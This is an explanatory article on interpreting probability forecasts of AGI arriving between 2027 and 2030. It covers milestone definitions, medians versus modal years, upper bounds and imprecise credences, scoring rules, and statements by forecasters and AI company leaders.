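# Probability estimates for AGI by 2027 to 2030: upper bounds, central estimates and how to compare them

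## What a probability of AGI by a given year states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters have published probabilities ranging from far below 1% to above 50% that it will exist by a given year between 2027 and 2030. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because people use "AGI" for different events, or because some numbers are best guesses and others are upper bounds.

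The investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the claim in its title and adds that AGI will not be imminent then either.

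These read as a yes, a maybe and a no, and each is incomplete. Benaich doesn't define AGI, so, as Lee complains, nobody will know a year from now what to score the prediction against. Lifland and colleagues define their milestone, but their probability assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development and would be different without that assumption. The forum post's opening claim gives no probability, so someone could write it whether they thought the chance of AGI by then was 5% or one in a million.

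A usable forecast therefore has to fix four things:

- the milestone
- the date
- the assumptions
- the form of the number (best guess, bound or range)

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives an older estimate of around 6% for "powerful AI" by early 2027, and explains what would count as powerful AI.

### One distribution, several honest summaries

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is true, stated as a probability. For an event with an unknown date, one credence is not enough. The forecaster has to spread 100% over all the years in which the event might happen, and keep some back for "never". Here is an invented example for a single milestone, seen from December 2026:

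| Period | Chance it happens in this period | Chance it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 16% | 28% |
| 2029 | 11% | 39% |
| 2030 | 8% | 47% |
| 2031 | 4% | 51% |
| 2032–2035 | 11% | 62% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 76% |
| 2046–2100 | 12% | 88% |
| After 2100, or never | 12% | – |

The right-hand column is the cumulative probability, which never falls as the date moves later. The median year is the year in which it passes 50%, here 2031. The modal year is the single most likely year, here 2028, though the cumulative probability by the end of that year is only 28%. Other percentiles are defined in the same way as the median. The 10th percentile falls in 2027, the 25th in 2028, the 75th around 2045, and the 90th after 2100, if it is reached at all. There is no average date because there is some probability that AGI never arrives.

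The mode comes well before the median because the distribution has a long right tail, with a little probability on each of many late years. An author at the AI Futures Project, replying to a reader, pointed out that computing power and the research workforce are projected to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the later probability over more years.

So this imaginary forecaster can tell one journalist that 2028 is the likeliest year and another that the event will probably not come before 2031, without contradicting herself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in that year, is a similar case. In November 2025 the team added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had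 already reported at the launch that the lead author's median had slipped to 2028 and that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested that readers should perhaps take the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

A single year can leave out much of a forecast, as Kokotajlo's own distribution shows. The philosopher Toby Ord described it earlier in 2026. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the distribution peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and had a median of 2030. The middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

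### Dates, conditions and the form of the number

"By 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. In the invented table, the probability is 39% on the first reading and 47% on the second. The same ambiguity arises in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. To compare this with other groups' forecasts, the review infers roughly 25% by 2029.

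The ambiguity matters more when the date is near. In early December 2026, "by 2027" could mean within about one month or within about thirteen. From here on, "by" a year means on or before 31 December of that year, unless a source defines it differently. The forum post uses 1 January 2030, which is in effect the end of 2029, a year earlier than "by 2030" under this convention.

Some forecasters give a number of years from now instead of a calendar year. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. He said this in 2026, so it points to 2028 or 2029. If he repeats it in 2027, his forecast will have moved to 2029 or 2030.

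People can easily leave out a forecast's assumptions when they quote it. In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, answered a question about AGI, and the result is often quoted as "experts say 2050". Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The 2050 median assumes that this happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's unconditional chance by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. This calculation is approximate because group medians do not multiply exactly.

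Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at "under 50%". This is an upper bound and does not give his exact estimate, though he adds that it is not far under. A range such as 35–65% is also ambiguous because it may cover several people's best guesses or one person's uncertainty.

### The milestones side by side

The milestone causes the most confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human review, separates three stages that people run together. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. It then goes into widely used products, and later it measurably changes the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major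 effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. The gaps between stages are hard to predict. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

Even within the first stage, the definitions differ widely. The forecasting site Metaculus runs two AGI questions. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the tests for the weaker one, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces criteria from the main one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the latest wording of Automated Coder, an AI Futures Project milestone. The table goes from easier to harder as far as possible.

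| Milestone | What has to be true | Worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI | AI passes a Turing test of the Loebner Prize type, scores 90% on questions that need everyday knowledge, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics and explores every room of an old Atari game | Four narrow tests, no job |
| Metaculus, main question | One system meets four conditions, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and robotic manipulation | Needs a body as well as a mind |
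| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Humans may still add something |
| Full automation of AI research | AI does all the research and engineering at an AI company without human researchers | Covers one industry |
| 99% of remote jobs | AI could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs | The last few jobs decide the date |
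| LEAP's AGI | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Must be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | May exist only inside a lab |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No exemption for physical work |
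| Full automation of labor | Machines can take over every occupation | Asks about jobs instead of tasks |

Parts of this order follow from the definitions. AI research includes coding, so fully automating the research means automating the coding. HLMI covers everything TED-AI does, plus physical work and a price requirement. The order in the middle of the table is less certain. LEAP requires stronger performance than the remote-jobs milestone but allows failure on a tenth of the tasks. It also requires a product on sale at an acceptable price, so a secret TED-AI could exist before LEAP's AGI, which the table ranks as easier. Metaculus's main question hardly fits this order. 80,000 Hours considers it too strict because it includes robotics and too loose because it doesn't require long projects or original science.

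Forecasts also use similar or identical names for different milestones. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" of Lifland and colleagues is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. This bar is slightly lower than full automation, because a company could meet it while its human staff still contributed something. Sarma and colleagues use the label HLMI both for an older definition, machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and for the much harder milestone of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

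AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave medians 69 years apart for the last two rows, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor, although the two look nearly equivalent. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the second requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. 80,000 Hours notes that occupations are just bundles of tasks and suspects that some respondents did not think the questions through, which seems at least as likely an explanation.

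How much harder one milestone is than another is also a poor guide to how much later it will arrive. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly once AI can take over AI research, because the automated researchers would build it. On that view, AI could reach several of the milestones in the table within a short period. A forecaster who expects each one to need its own breakthrough would spread them over decades.

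### Whether it has already happened

In late 2026 the strongest models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress has been quick. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take human experts about three hours. In the autumn METR, which made that measurement, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most groups, himself included, had expected slower progress.

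Some people think AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current language models count as AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account for their university, they take general intelligence to mean breadth across domains with real competence in each. They argue that it cannot require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual person has either, or a human-like mind, because that only describes how our own intelligence evolved. They sort the evidence into three tiers, as one might when judging a person: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. They held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third is more than we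 ask of nearly any human.

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. They also reject the objection that models lack bodies, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Their argument is strong against anyone who says that a single flaw disqualifies a machine, but it is less useful for forecasting. "Human-level intelligence" includes many abilities, and a model can have enough of them to satisfy a philosopher while falling short of LEAP's definition, which requires it to outperform strong professionals in every office occupation. Chen and colleagues also reject economic tests as a measure of intelligence, and such tests make up most of the table above.

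By September, industry leaders had joined the dispute, reaching opposite conclusions about the same model under the same written definition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said the world was now in the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, disagreed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. In his view, Astra does not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

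Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Hikers see the cloud from a distance and plan for it, bringing ropes for the poor visibility inside and cameras for the view from above. Hours later they notice a faint haze. Visibility drops gradually, and nobody can say when they entered the cloud. The concept of the cloud was sensible, but it was most useful when they were furthest away. Ord sets the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the *Nature* article does, but grants that the haze has already begun.

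Vagueness in the definition of "AGI" affects the probabilities for near dates more than those for distant ones. Suppose AGI arrives two years later under a strict definition than under a loose one, and shift the whole invented distribution by two years. The chance by 2045 falls from 76% to about 73%, while the chance by 2029 falls from 39% to 12%. When AGI seemed decades off, forecasters could leave the definition loose because their uncertainty about the date was much larger than the difference between definitions. For 2027 to 2030, that uncertainty and that difference are about the same size.

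An exact definition makes a forecast easier to check but can make it less useful for planning. Ord prefers to forecast the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours and that is doubling the pace of science and technology, because that point matters for planning. One reader objected that people would argue for years over whether it had come. Ord agreed that the milestone was vague but kept it. He replied that a forecast of something checkable, like AI doing 99% of remote jobs, depends on the last 1%, perhaps jobs that only a human may legally do, and that forecasters must still guess how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe.

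## Upper bounds, lower bounds and best guesses

Even when two people agree on a definition of AGI and a deadline of the end of 2030, an estimate of "under 10%" could mean several different things.

| What "under 10%" may mean | What follows about her best guess | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling: she has one number in mind and keeps it back | It is below 10% | That it is anywhere near 10% |
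| The top of a range: she thinks the evidence supports no single number | She may not have one | That she believes the middle of the range |
| A high percentile: she is 95% sure that more thought would leave her below 10% | It is at most 14.5% | That it is below 10% |
| A coarse bin: someone offered her a list of boxes and she ticked the lowest | It is below 10%, if she took the boxes literally | That she could tell 1% from 8% |
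| A dismissal: she thinks the idea isn't worth discussing | It is probably low | Any number |

### Ceilings, percentiles and bins

A forecaster may round an estimate up to be safe. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum and doubts that AGI is near, did so in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025). She put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), then added that her best guess, if she stopped to think about it, might be below 1 in 10,000. She attributed the difference to an impulse to herd towards other people's predictions, which she considers bad practice. Recording 0.1% as her best guess could therefore overstate it by a factor of ten or more.

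But an upper bound can also be only slightly above the central estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived yet. "Under 10%" is true of both Davidson's estimate and Bouchard's, though Davidson's is hundreds of times higher.

A lower bound can also be far below a forecaster's best guess. Lifland and colleagues asked Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, how much AI assistance already speeds up coding. His median was a factor of 2, and he thought 1.04 was something like a lower bound. A reader who saw only the lower bound would think he put the speed-up at 4%, when his median estimate was 100%.

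Knowing both ends of a range isn't enough to work out the best guess either. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives three estimates of the probability of transformative AI by 2036, taken from a report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI training with the human brain. Her conservative estimate was 2%, her aggressive estimate 45% and her best guess 18%. The midpoint of the outer two is 23.5% and their geometric mean is 9.5%, so neither of these obvious ways to estimate her best guess gives 18%.

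Unlike the other readings, the percentile reading allows the best guess to lie above the stated bound. In late November 2025 Bouchard lowered her ceiling to 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, and extended the date to the end of 2034. At first she also attached a confidence of over 95%. One reader asked what she was 95% sure of, and another suggested she was 95% sure that if she studied the question for ten times longer, her estimate would be between 0 and 0.02%. Bouchard decided that the probability already reflected all her uncertainty, so the confidence figure was redundant.

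The suggested meaning is coherent, though, and has a consequence that is easy to miss. Someone's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold after more thought, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. (If she expected to end up higher on average, she should move up now.) Say there is a 95% chance that further study takes her to 0.01% and a 5% chance that it takes her to 2%. Then her credence today should be

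0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.11%

which is more than five times the 0.02% she was 95% sure of staying under. In the extreme case, where the remaining 5% leads to certainty that AGI is coming, it would be about 5%. The 14.5% in the table comes from the same sum: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100%.

Bouchard's change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 also shows how coarse very small numbers can be. She had taken the first figure from a comparison: AGI seemed less likely to her than a third-party candidate winning a US presidential election. Then she looked up what the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given the independent Evan McMullin in 2016, found 1 in 5,000, and cut her ceiling to match. A reader objected that McMullin's chances have nothing to do with AI. She agreed, and explained that her view of AGI hadn't changed, only her translation of it into a number. She also doubted that two people with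 the same gut feeling about a rare event would pick numbers within a factor of 100 of each other. If she's right about that, "1 in 5,000" from an individual is closer to a ticked box than to a measurement. (Survey answers such as "unlikely" have this problem in a milder form.)

Bouchard's earliest statements were dismissive. In October 2025 she wrote in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) that there was "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years. Elsewhere she said it was more likely that John F. Kennedy was still alive than that superintelligence would be in wide use by the end of 2030. This comparison makes her scepticism clear, but it can't be converted into a probability, which is partly why she later gave numerical estimates.

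The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues have run a series of experiments on how people interpret one-sided estimates. In *More Than X Is a Lot* (2008), Teigen reported that people take "more than X" as a hint that the amount is large and "less than X" as a hint that it is small. Someone whose credence is 7% can truthfully call it "more than 5%" or "less than 10%", but the first will probably sound like a warning and the second like reassurance.

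### Does a credence have to be one number?

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a forecaster with little evidence shouldn't have a single probability in mind. In their view, called imprecise probability, she has a set of probabilities, and "under 10%" gives the upper end of that set.

The statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) develops a theory of probability ranges in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI exists by the end of 2030. A person's lower probability corresponds to the highest price she would pay for the ticket, and her upper probability to the lowest price at which she would sell it. If she would buy at up to $1 and sell at $10 or more, her range is 1% to 10%, and she would neither buy nor sell at prices in between. For someone with a single probability of 4%, both prices are $4.

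In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), the philosopher James Joyce argues that evidence sometimes supports only a range of probabilities. Someone who always uses single probabilities will probably give heads 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of completely unknown bias, though she knows far more about the first. Joyce holds that a single number for the second coin is more precise than the evidence supports, and AGI looks much more like that case.

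Adam Elga replied in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) with a pair of bets. Here is a version with AGI. Ms A's range is 1% to 10%, and she knows that she will be offered both of these bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet 1: she loses $95 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and wins $6 if it doesn't.
- Bet 2: she wins $96 if AGI arrives by then, and loses $5 if it doesn't.

If Ms A takes both bets, she gains $1 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Someone with a single probability instead of a range never would, because Bet 1 is favorable below about 5.9% and Bet 2 is favorable above about 5.0%, so at least one is always favorable. But Ms A's range includes 10%, where Bet 1 loses her about $4 on average, and 1%, where Bet 2 loses her about the same. A rule that lets her refuse any bet that is unfavorable somewhere in her range therefore lets her refuse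 both and miss a certain $1 gain.

The natural answer is that Ms A should consider the two bets together and accept both. Elga thought this raised another problem. Bet 2 offers the same prospects whatever she decided about Bet 1, so he saw no reason why her freedom to refuse it should depend on that earlier decision. Defenders of ranges reply that people's plans often bind them in this way, and the dispute continues.

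Elga's argument is about how an ideally rational person would choose, and it doesn't convert a published range into a single number. If a forecaster gives 1% to 10% and means it, averaging the ends to get 5.5% assigns her a belief she has declined to hold. But she should give her readers a decision rule. With a single probability, she can weigh an action's expected benefits against its drawbacks. With a range, she also has to choose whether to plan for the top, the bottom or something in the middle, and that choice may matter more than the range.

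### Bounds on dates

An upper bound on the date AGI arrives sets a lower bound on the probability that it arrives by that date. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030" (quoted by Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*). If "almost certainly" means 95% or more, Amodei gave a probability of at least 95% that such AI would arrive by the end of 2030. Conversely, "not before 2030" would set a lower bound on the date and an upper bound on the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2029.

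Date ranges also imply probabilities. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 10% chance that the event comes before the interval begins. Early in 2026, Ord gave an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for AI that transforms the world, with a median of 2038. So he thought there was about a 10% chance by 2029, which readers couldn't work out from the median alone.

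In July 2026 Metaculus displayed a median of November 2030 for its main AGI question, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That range covers the middle half of the forecast, so it implies a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028. Anyone who mistook it for an 80% interval would put that chance at only 10%.

### "10% is this year"

In *AI Risk timelines*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, Colbourn (2026) stated in the title that there was a 10% chance of AGI that year, and called for a global pause. The figure came from a website that combines several forecasts into one date with an 80% interval, which began in 2027. According to the site, there was roughly a 10% chance of AGI arriving before the lower bound, and Colbourn concluded that this 10% applied to 2026.

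This works only if the interval began on 1 January 2027. For example, the invented forecaster from the previous section gives 12% to 2027, spread evenly over the year, so her 10th percentile falls around the end of October 2027. A website that displays only years would show "2027", and a reader following Colbourn's reasoning would then put 10% of her probability before 2027, where she has put none. Colbourn allowed that other forecasts might place the 10% point in 2027, but thought it made little difference because even 18 months would be a crisis.

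Another forum user, Marcus Abramovitch, replied that he didn't think the probability of AGI that year was above 10%, nor the probability of doom if AGI came. His first claim is strictly compatible with Colbourn's figure of 10%, though it reads as a contradiction. Colbourn answered that many informed people did put it above 10%, and cited the combined forecast, which by his own account gave only about 10%. Neither asked for the other's best guess, and Abramovitch might have meant 8% or 0.5%. He later described his timelines as medium, or perhaps long by the forum's standards, and based them on base rates and on current systems and their progress. Together, his two upper bounds put the chance of AGI in 2026 followed by doom at no more than 1%. Even so, he considered AI risk among the most important things to work on.

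A third user, fergusq, raised the more damaging objection that the forecasts were about the wrong event. Colbourn's argument depends on an AI that can improve itself rapidly, but the Metaculus questions behind the figure are about whether an AI achieves a list of test results. fergusq thought someone could train a single existing model to meet most of the easier question's conditions without making anything dangerous. Colbourn agreed but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this. He suggested that the most relevant test would be whether an AI could do AI research as well as the top companies' staff, but worried that it might be too late to act once an AI passed. fergusq advised forecasting automated research directly.

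With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the outcome won't settle the argument over these estimates. Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance fail to happen nine times out of ten, and people also disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### The sceptic's very small numbers

Bouchard also commented under Colbourn's post. She put the probability of anyone creating AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, and the probability for 2026 at virtually zero. She repeats the ten-year figure on her forum profile. In a separate thread, she had said "well under 0.05%" for the next ten years.

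All her figures are upper bounds, so they are consistent with one another. A steady credence of 1 in 200,000, for example, would fit them all. The bounds fell between October and January, but that alone doesn't show whether she became more confident.

In the thread with the 0.05% figure, David Mathers, a paid forecaster for the company Good Judgment, asked her whether it was a subjective guess, and she replied that of course it was. She thought such guesses, including her own, had very little meaning or value, and that making them might be worse than making none. She had at first refused to give a number, and gave one only because it seemed to be required to join the conversation. She would have preferred to discuss the technical obstacles.

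Other people share her reluctance. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that stating a probability encourages people to copy one another and form shallow camps. It also argues that the probability mixes questions the forecaster has thought about with ones they haven't, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in 15 years.

Mathers replied that confidence in a low number is also a forecast. Bouchard had criticised *AI 2027* for resting on its authors' intuitions. Mathers agreed that it did, but thought judgment was unavoidable and could improve a forecast. A forecaster might extend the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can do, then add 15 months because test results overstate performance in real work. He thought this made the forecast more subjective but also more accurate. Bouchard replied that performance on tests might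 never carry over to real work. No level of skill at Go, she said, would have suggested that AlphaGo could bake a croissant. Mathers thought this was still an informed guess, "made up" in the sense she objected to. He argued that if nobody can predict technology five years ahead, she could fairly criticise people who are sure that AGI is near, but she shouldn't be very sure that it is far off.

I̶t̶ is hard to see a way round this.

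Bouchard's essay lists problems that scaling up current models won't solve, such as learning from video. She explains in a footnote that she isn't calling a solution within seven years extremely unlikely, only that "we have no idea when it will be solved". That uncertainty justifies a wide spread of dates, but it doesn't justify a probability as low as 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 10% if Bouchard's case against near-term AGI is mistaken. To keep her overall estimate below 0.01%, she has to be at least 99.9% sure that her case is sound. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* uses this kind of reasoning to set a lower bound, arguing that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Mathers defended the idea because he thought people should give some real probability to being wrong about a hard question on which other smart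 people disagree. A commenter replied that the estimate for any single decade should start far below 1%, because superintelligence might come in any of so many decades, and that there was little evidence to raise it. But this treats a decade of enormous investment in AI like any other. Davidson's model, which also leaves out the details of the technology, gives 8%.

Mathers didn't claim to have a proof. He guessed that AGI was about 25 years away, with huge uncertainty, and thought the chance of it arriving within a decade was over 1%. He couldn't justify ruling out that AGI was more than 20 further jumps away, each as large as the recent ones.

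Later results have also weakened one of Bouchard's premises. She argued in November 2025 that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and she told Mathers that if they began to do so independently, that would be important evidence for near-term AGI. In 2026 AI models solved major open problems in mathematics. She had also said that success in mathematics alone might matter only for mathematics, and that an AI that behaved like a curious toddler would impress her more. Still, her upper bounds predate those results and shouldn't be quoted as though she had set them afterwards.

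### When a bound is enough

A bound can be enough to make a decision, even without a best guess. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would save $100 million if AGI arrived by the end of 2030. It pays for itself on average if the probability of AGI by then is above 2 ÷ 100, or 2%.

| Statement | Expected saving | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| "Under 0.01%" | Less than $10,000 | No |
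| "Under 10%" | Anything from $0 to $10 million | Undecided |
| "At least 1%" | $1 million or more | Undecided |
| "At least 5%" | $5 million or more | Yes |

If a precaution is justified only when a probability is above some threshold, an upper bound below the threshold shows that the precaution isn't justified, and a lower bound above it shows that it is. This holds whether the bound is a limit on a single probability or the end of a range. It doesn't hold when the bound is a percentile of the probabilities someone might reach after more thought. Someone who is 95% sure that more thought would bring her probability below 0.01% could still have a probability of up to about 5% today, which is enough to justify the precaution, because in the remaining 5% of cases she might become almost certain.

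Thresholds also show which disagreements are worth having. *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* argues that it mattered a good deal whether people put the probability of AGI by 2050 above or below 10%, but much less whether they put it at one third or two thirds. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point with an example. If 30% of experts say an airplane will explode and 70% say it won't, people shouldn't treat the disagreement as a reason to board.

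The airplane is an easy case because staying on the ground is a small sacrifice and certain to work. Commenters on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* dispute what the threshold for AI should be. One suspects that less than a 10% chance of AGI in the near future would justify current spending on AI safety. Another points out that the spending also has to help. Donors have funded both an organisation that later sped up commercial AI and lobbyists who want to pause AI, and it is implausible that both were good causes. If a precaution has only a one in four chance of working, the 2% threshold becomes 8%, and if it might do harm, the threshold rises further.

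### Should the 10% year be the headline?

Colbourn's 2026 post updated his argument in *AGI x-risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2022) that forecasters should lead with the year by which they see a 10% chance of AGI, and treat that year as the deadline for making AI safe. Leading with the median encourages people to prepare for a date when there is already a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing far more than it does about AI.

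Colbourn claimed a growing consensus that there was at least a 10% chance within ten years, but he relied on one analyst's estimate of more than 10% within fourteen. When Stefan Schubert objected to this evidence, Colbourn conceded that the estimate might come to only 6 or 7% within ten years, but said this wouldn't change his actions much. So 10%, a round number, wasn't really his threshold. A threshold has to be based on the benefits and drawbacks of the precautions.

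A different objection is that plans should focus on particular futures. *When you plan according to your AI timelines, should you put* suggests concentrating on those in which people manage to build AI that shares human goals. It predicts that in most of them someone will have delayed AGI by more than five years, so plans should centre on a later date, roughly 30 years out in the author's own case. This makes sense for someone choosing research that will be useful only if there is time for it, but it is poor advice for anyone whose work could help cause the delay, because the plan assumes that this work has already succeeded.

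Ord worries about headline years because most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event hasn't happened. If forecasters lead with the year by which they give AGI a 10% chance, and their forecasts are well calibrated, nine out of ten of those years will pass without AGI. He favors giving the whole probability distribution. He also wants governments to hedge by preparing for early AGI more than its probability alone would warrant, though he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be hedging too much in this way.

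Forecasters can also have similar 10% years and very different medians. Kokotajlo's 10% year is 2027 and Ord's is about 2029, while their medians, 2030 and 2038, are eight years apart (for somewhat different milestones). Colbourn is right that the median is a bad deadline, but the 10% year makes sense as a replacement only if it appears with the median and an explanation of why 10% was chosen.

### Why nobody can score a bound

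Forecasters measure their accuracy with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The version of the logarithmic score used here is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't, so it depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores.

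Under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes q and reports p, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

Each rule needs a value for p, and "under 10%" doesn't supply one. These three forecasters could all have said it:

| Actual credence | Brier, no AGI | Brier, AGI | Logarithmic, no AGI | Logarithmic, AGI |
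|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.0081 | 0.83 | 0.094 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

If AGI doesn't arrive, the three score almost equally well. If it does, the third forecaster's logarithmic penalty is nearly four times the first's, but their Brier scores are almost the same because the Brier score can't exceed 1. Scoring everyone who said "under 10%" as if they had said 10% would give the third forecaster credit for caution she never showed. Anyone who pools bounds with best guesses must make a similar assumption.

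A large collection of bounds can be checked from one side. If someone says "under 10%" about a hundred unrelated events and 25 of them happen, her bounds were too low. If none happen, she passes, but so would someone who had said "under 90%" every time, so the test doesn't measure how informative the bounds are. It also requires many events, and AGI by 2030 is only one.

A decade without AGI would count heavily against the boldest forecasts but would hardly distinguish between the sceptical ones. One complaint on the forum is that a 2% chance of AGI within a decade is unfalsifiable, because a decade without AGI would fit a 2% forecast as well as a 0.002% one. That is nearly true of those two forecasts, whose logarithmic scores would be 0.02 and 0.00002 (lower is better). A 60% forecast would score 0.92.

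## What named researchers and company leaders say

Few of the people whose AGI dates make headlines have published a full probability distribution. Most have only answered an interviewer's question or written a sentence in an essay, so readers have to work out what number, if any, they committed to.

### Company leaders

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date.

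Dario Amodei's own statements are looser. In Anthropic's February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, he put the date at "almost certainly no later than 2030." *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January 2026, discusses the dangers of such AI, which he thought might arrive as soon as the next one to two years (Fortune, 2026). He added that it could also be considerably further out, so "as soon as" gives the early end of a range without a probability.

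A few weeks later, in the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he thought the "country of geniuses in a data center" was one year away and not ten. Amodei gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within ten years. He left about 5% for disasters, such as a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories, and another 5% for trouble with work that is hard to check, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end in one or two years. He had more of a hunch, at about 50/50, that the whole country of geniuses would arrive in one to three years.

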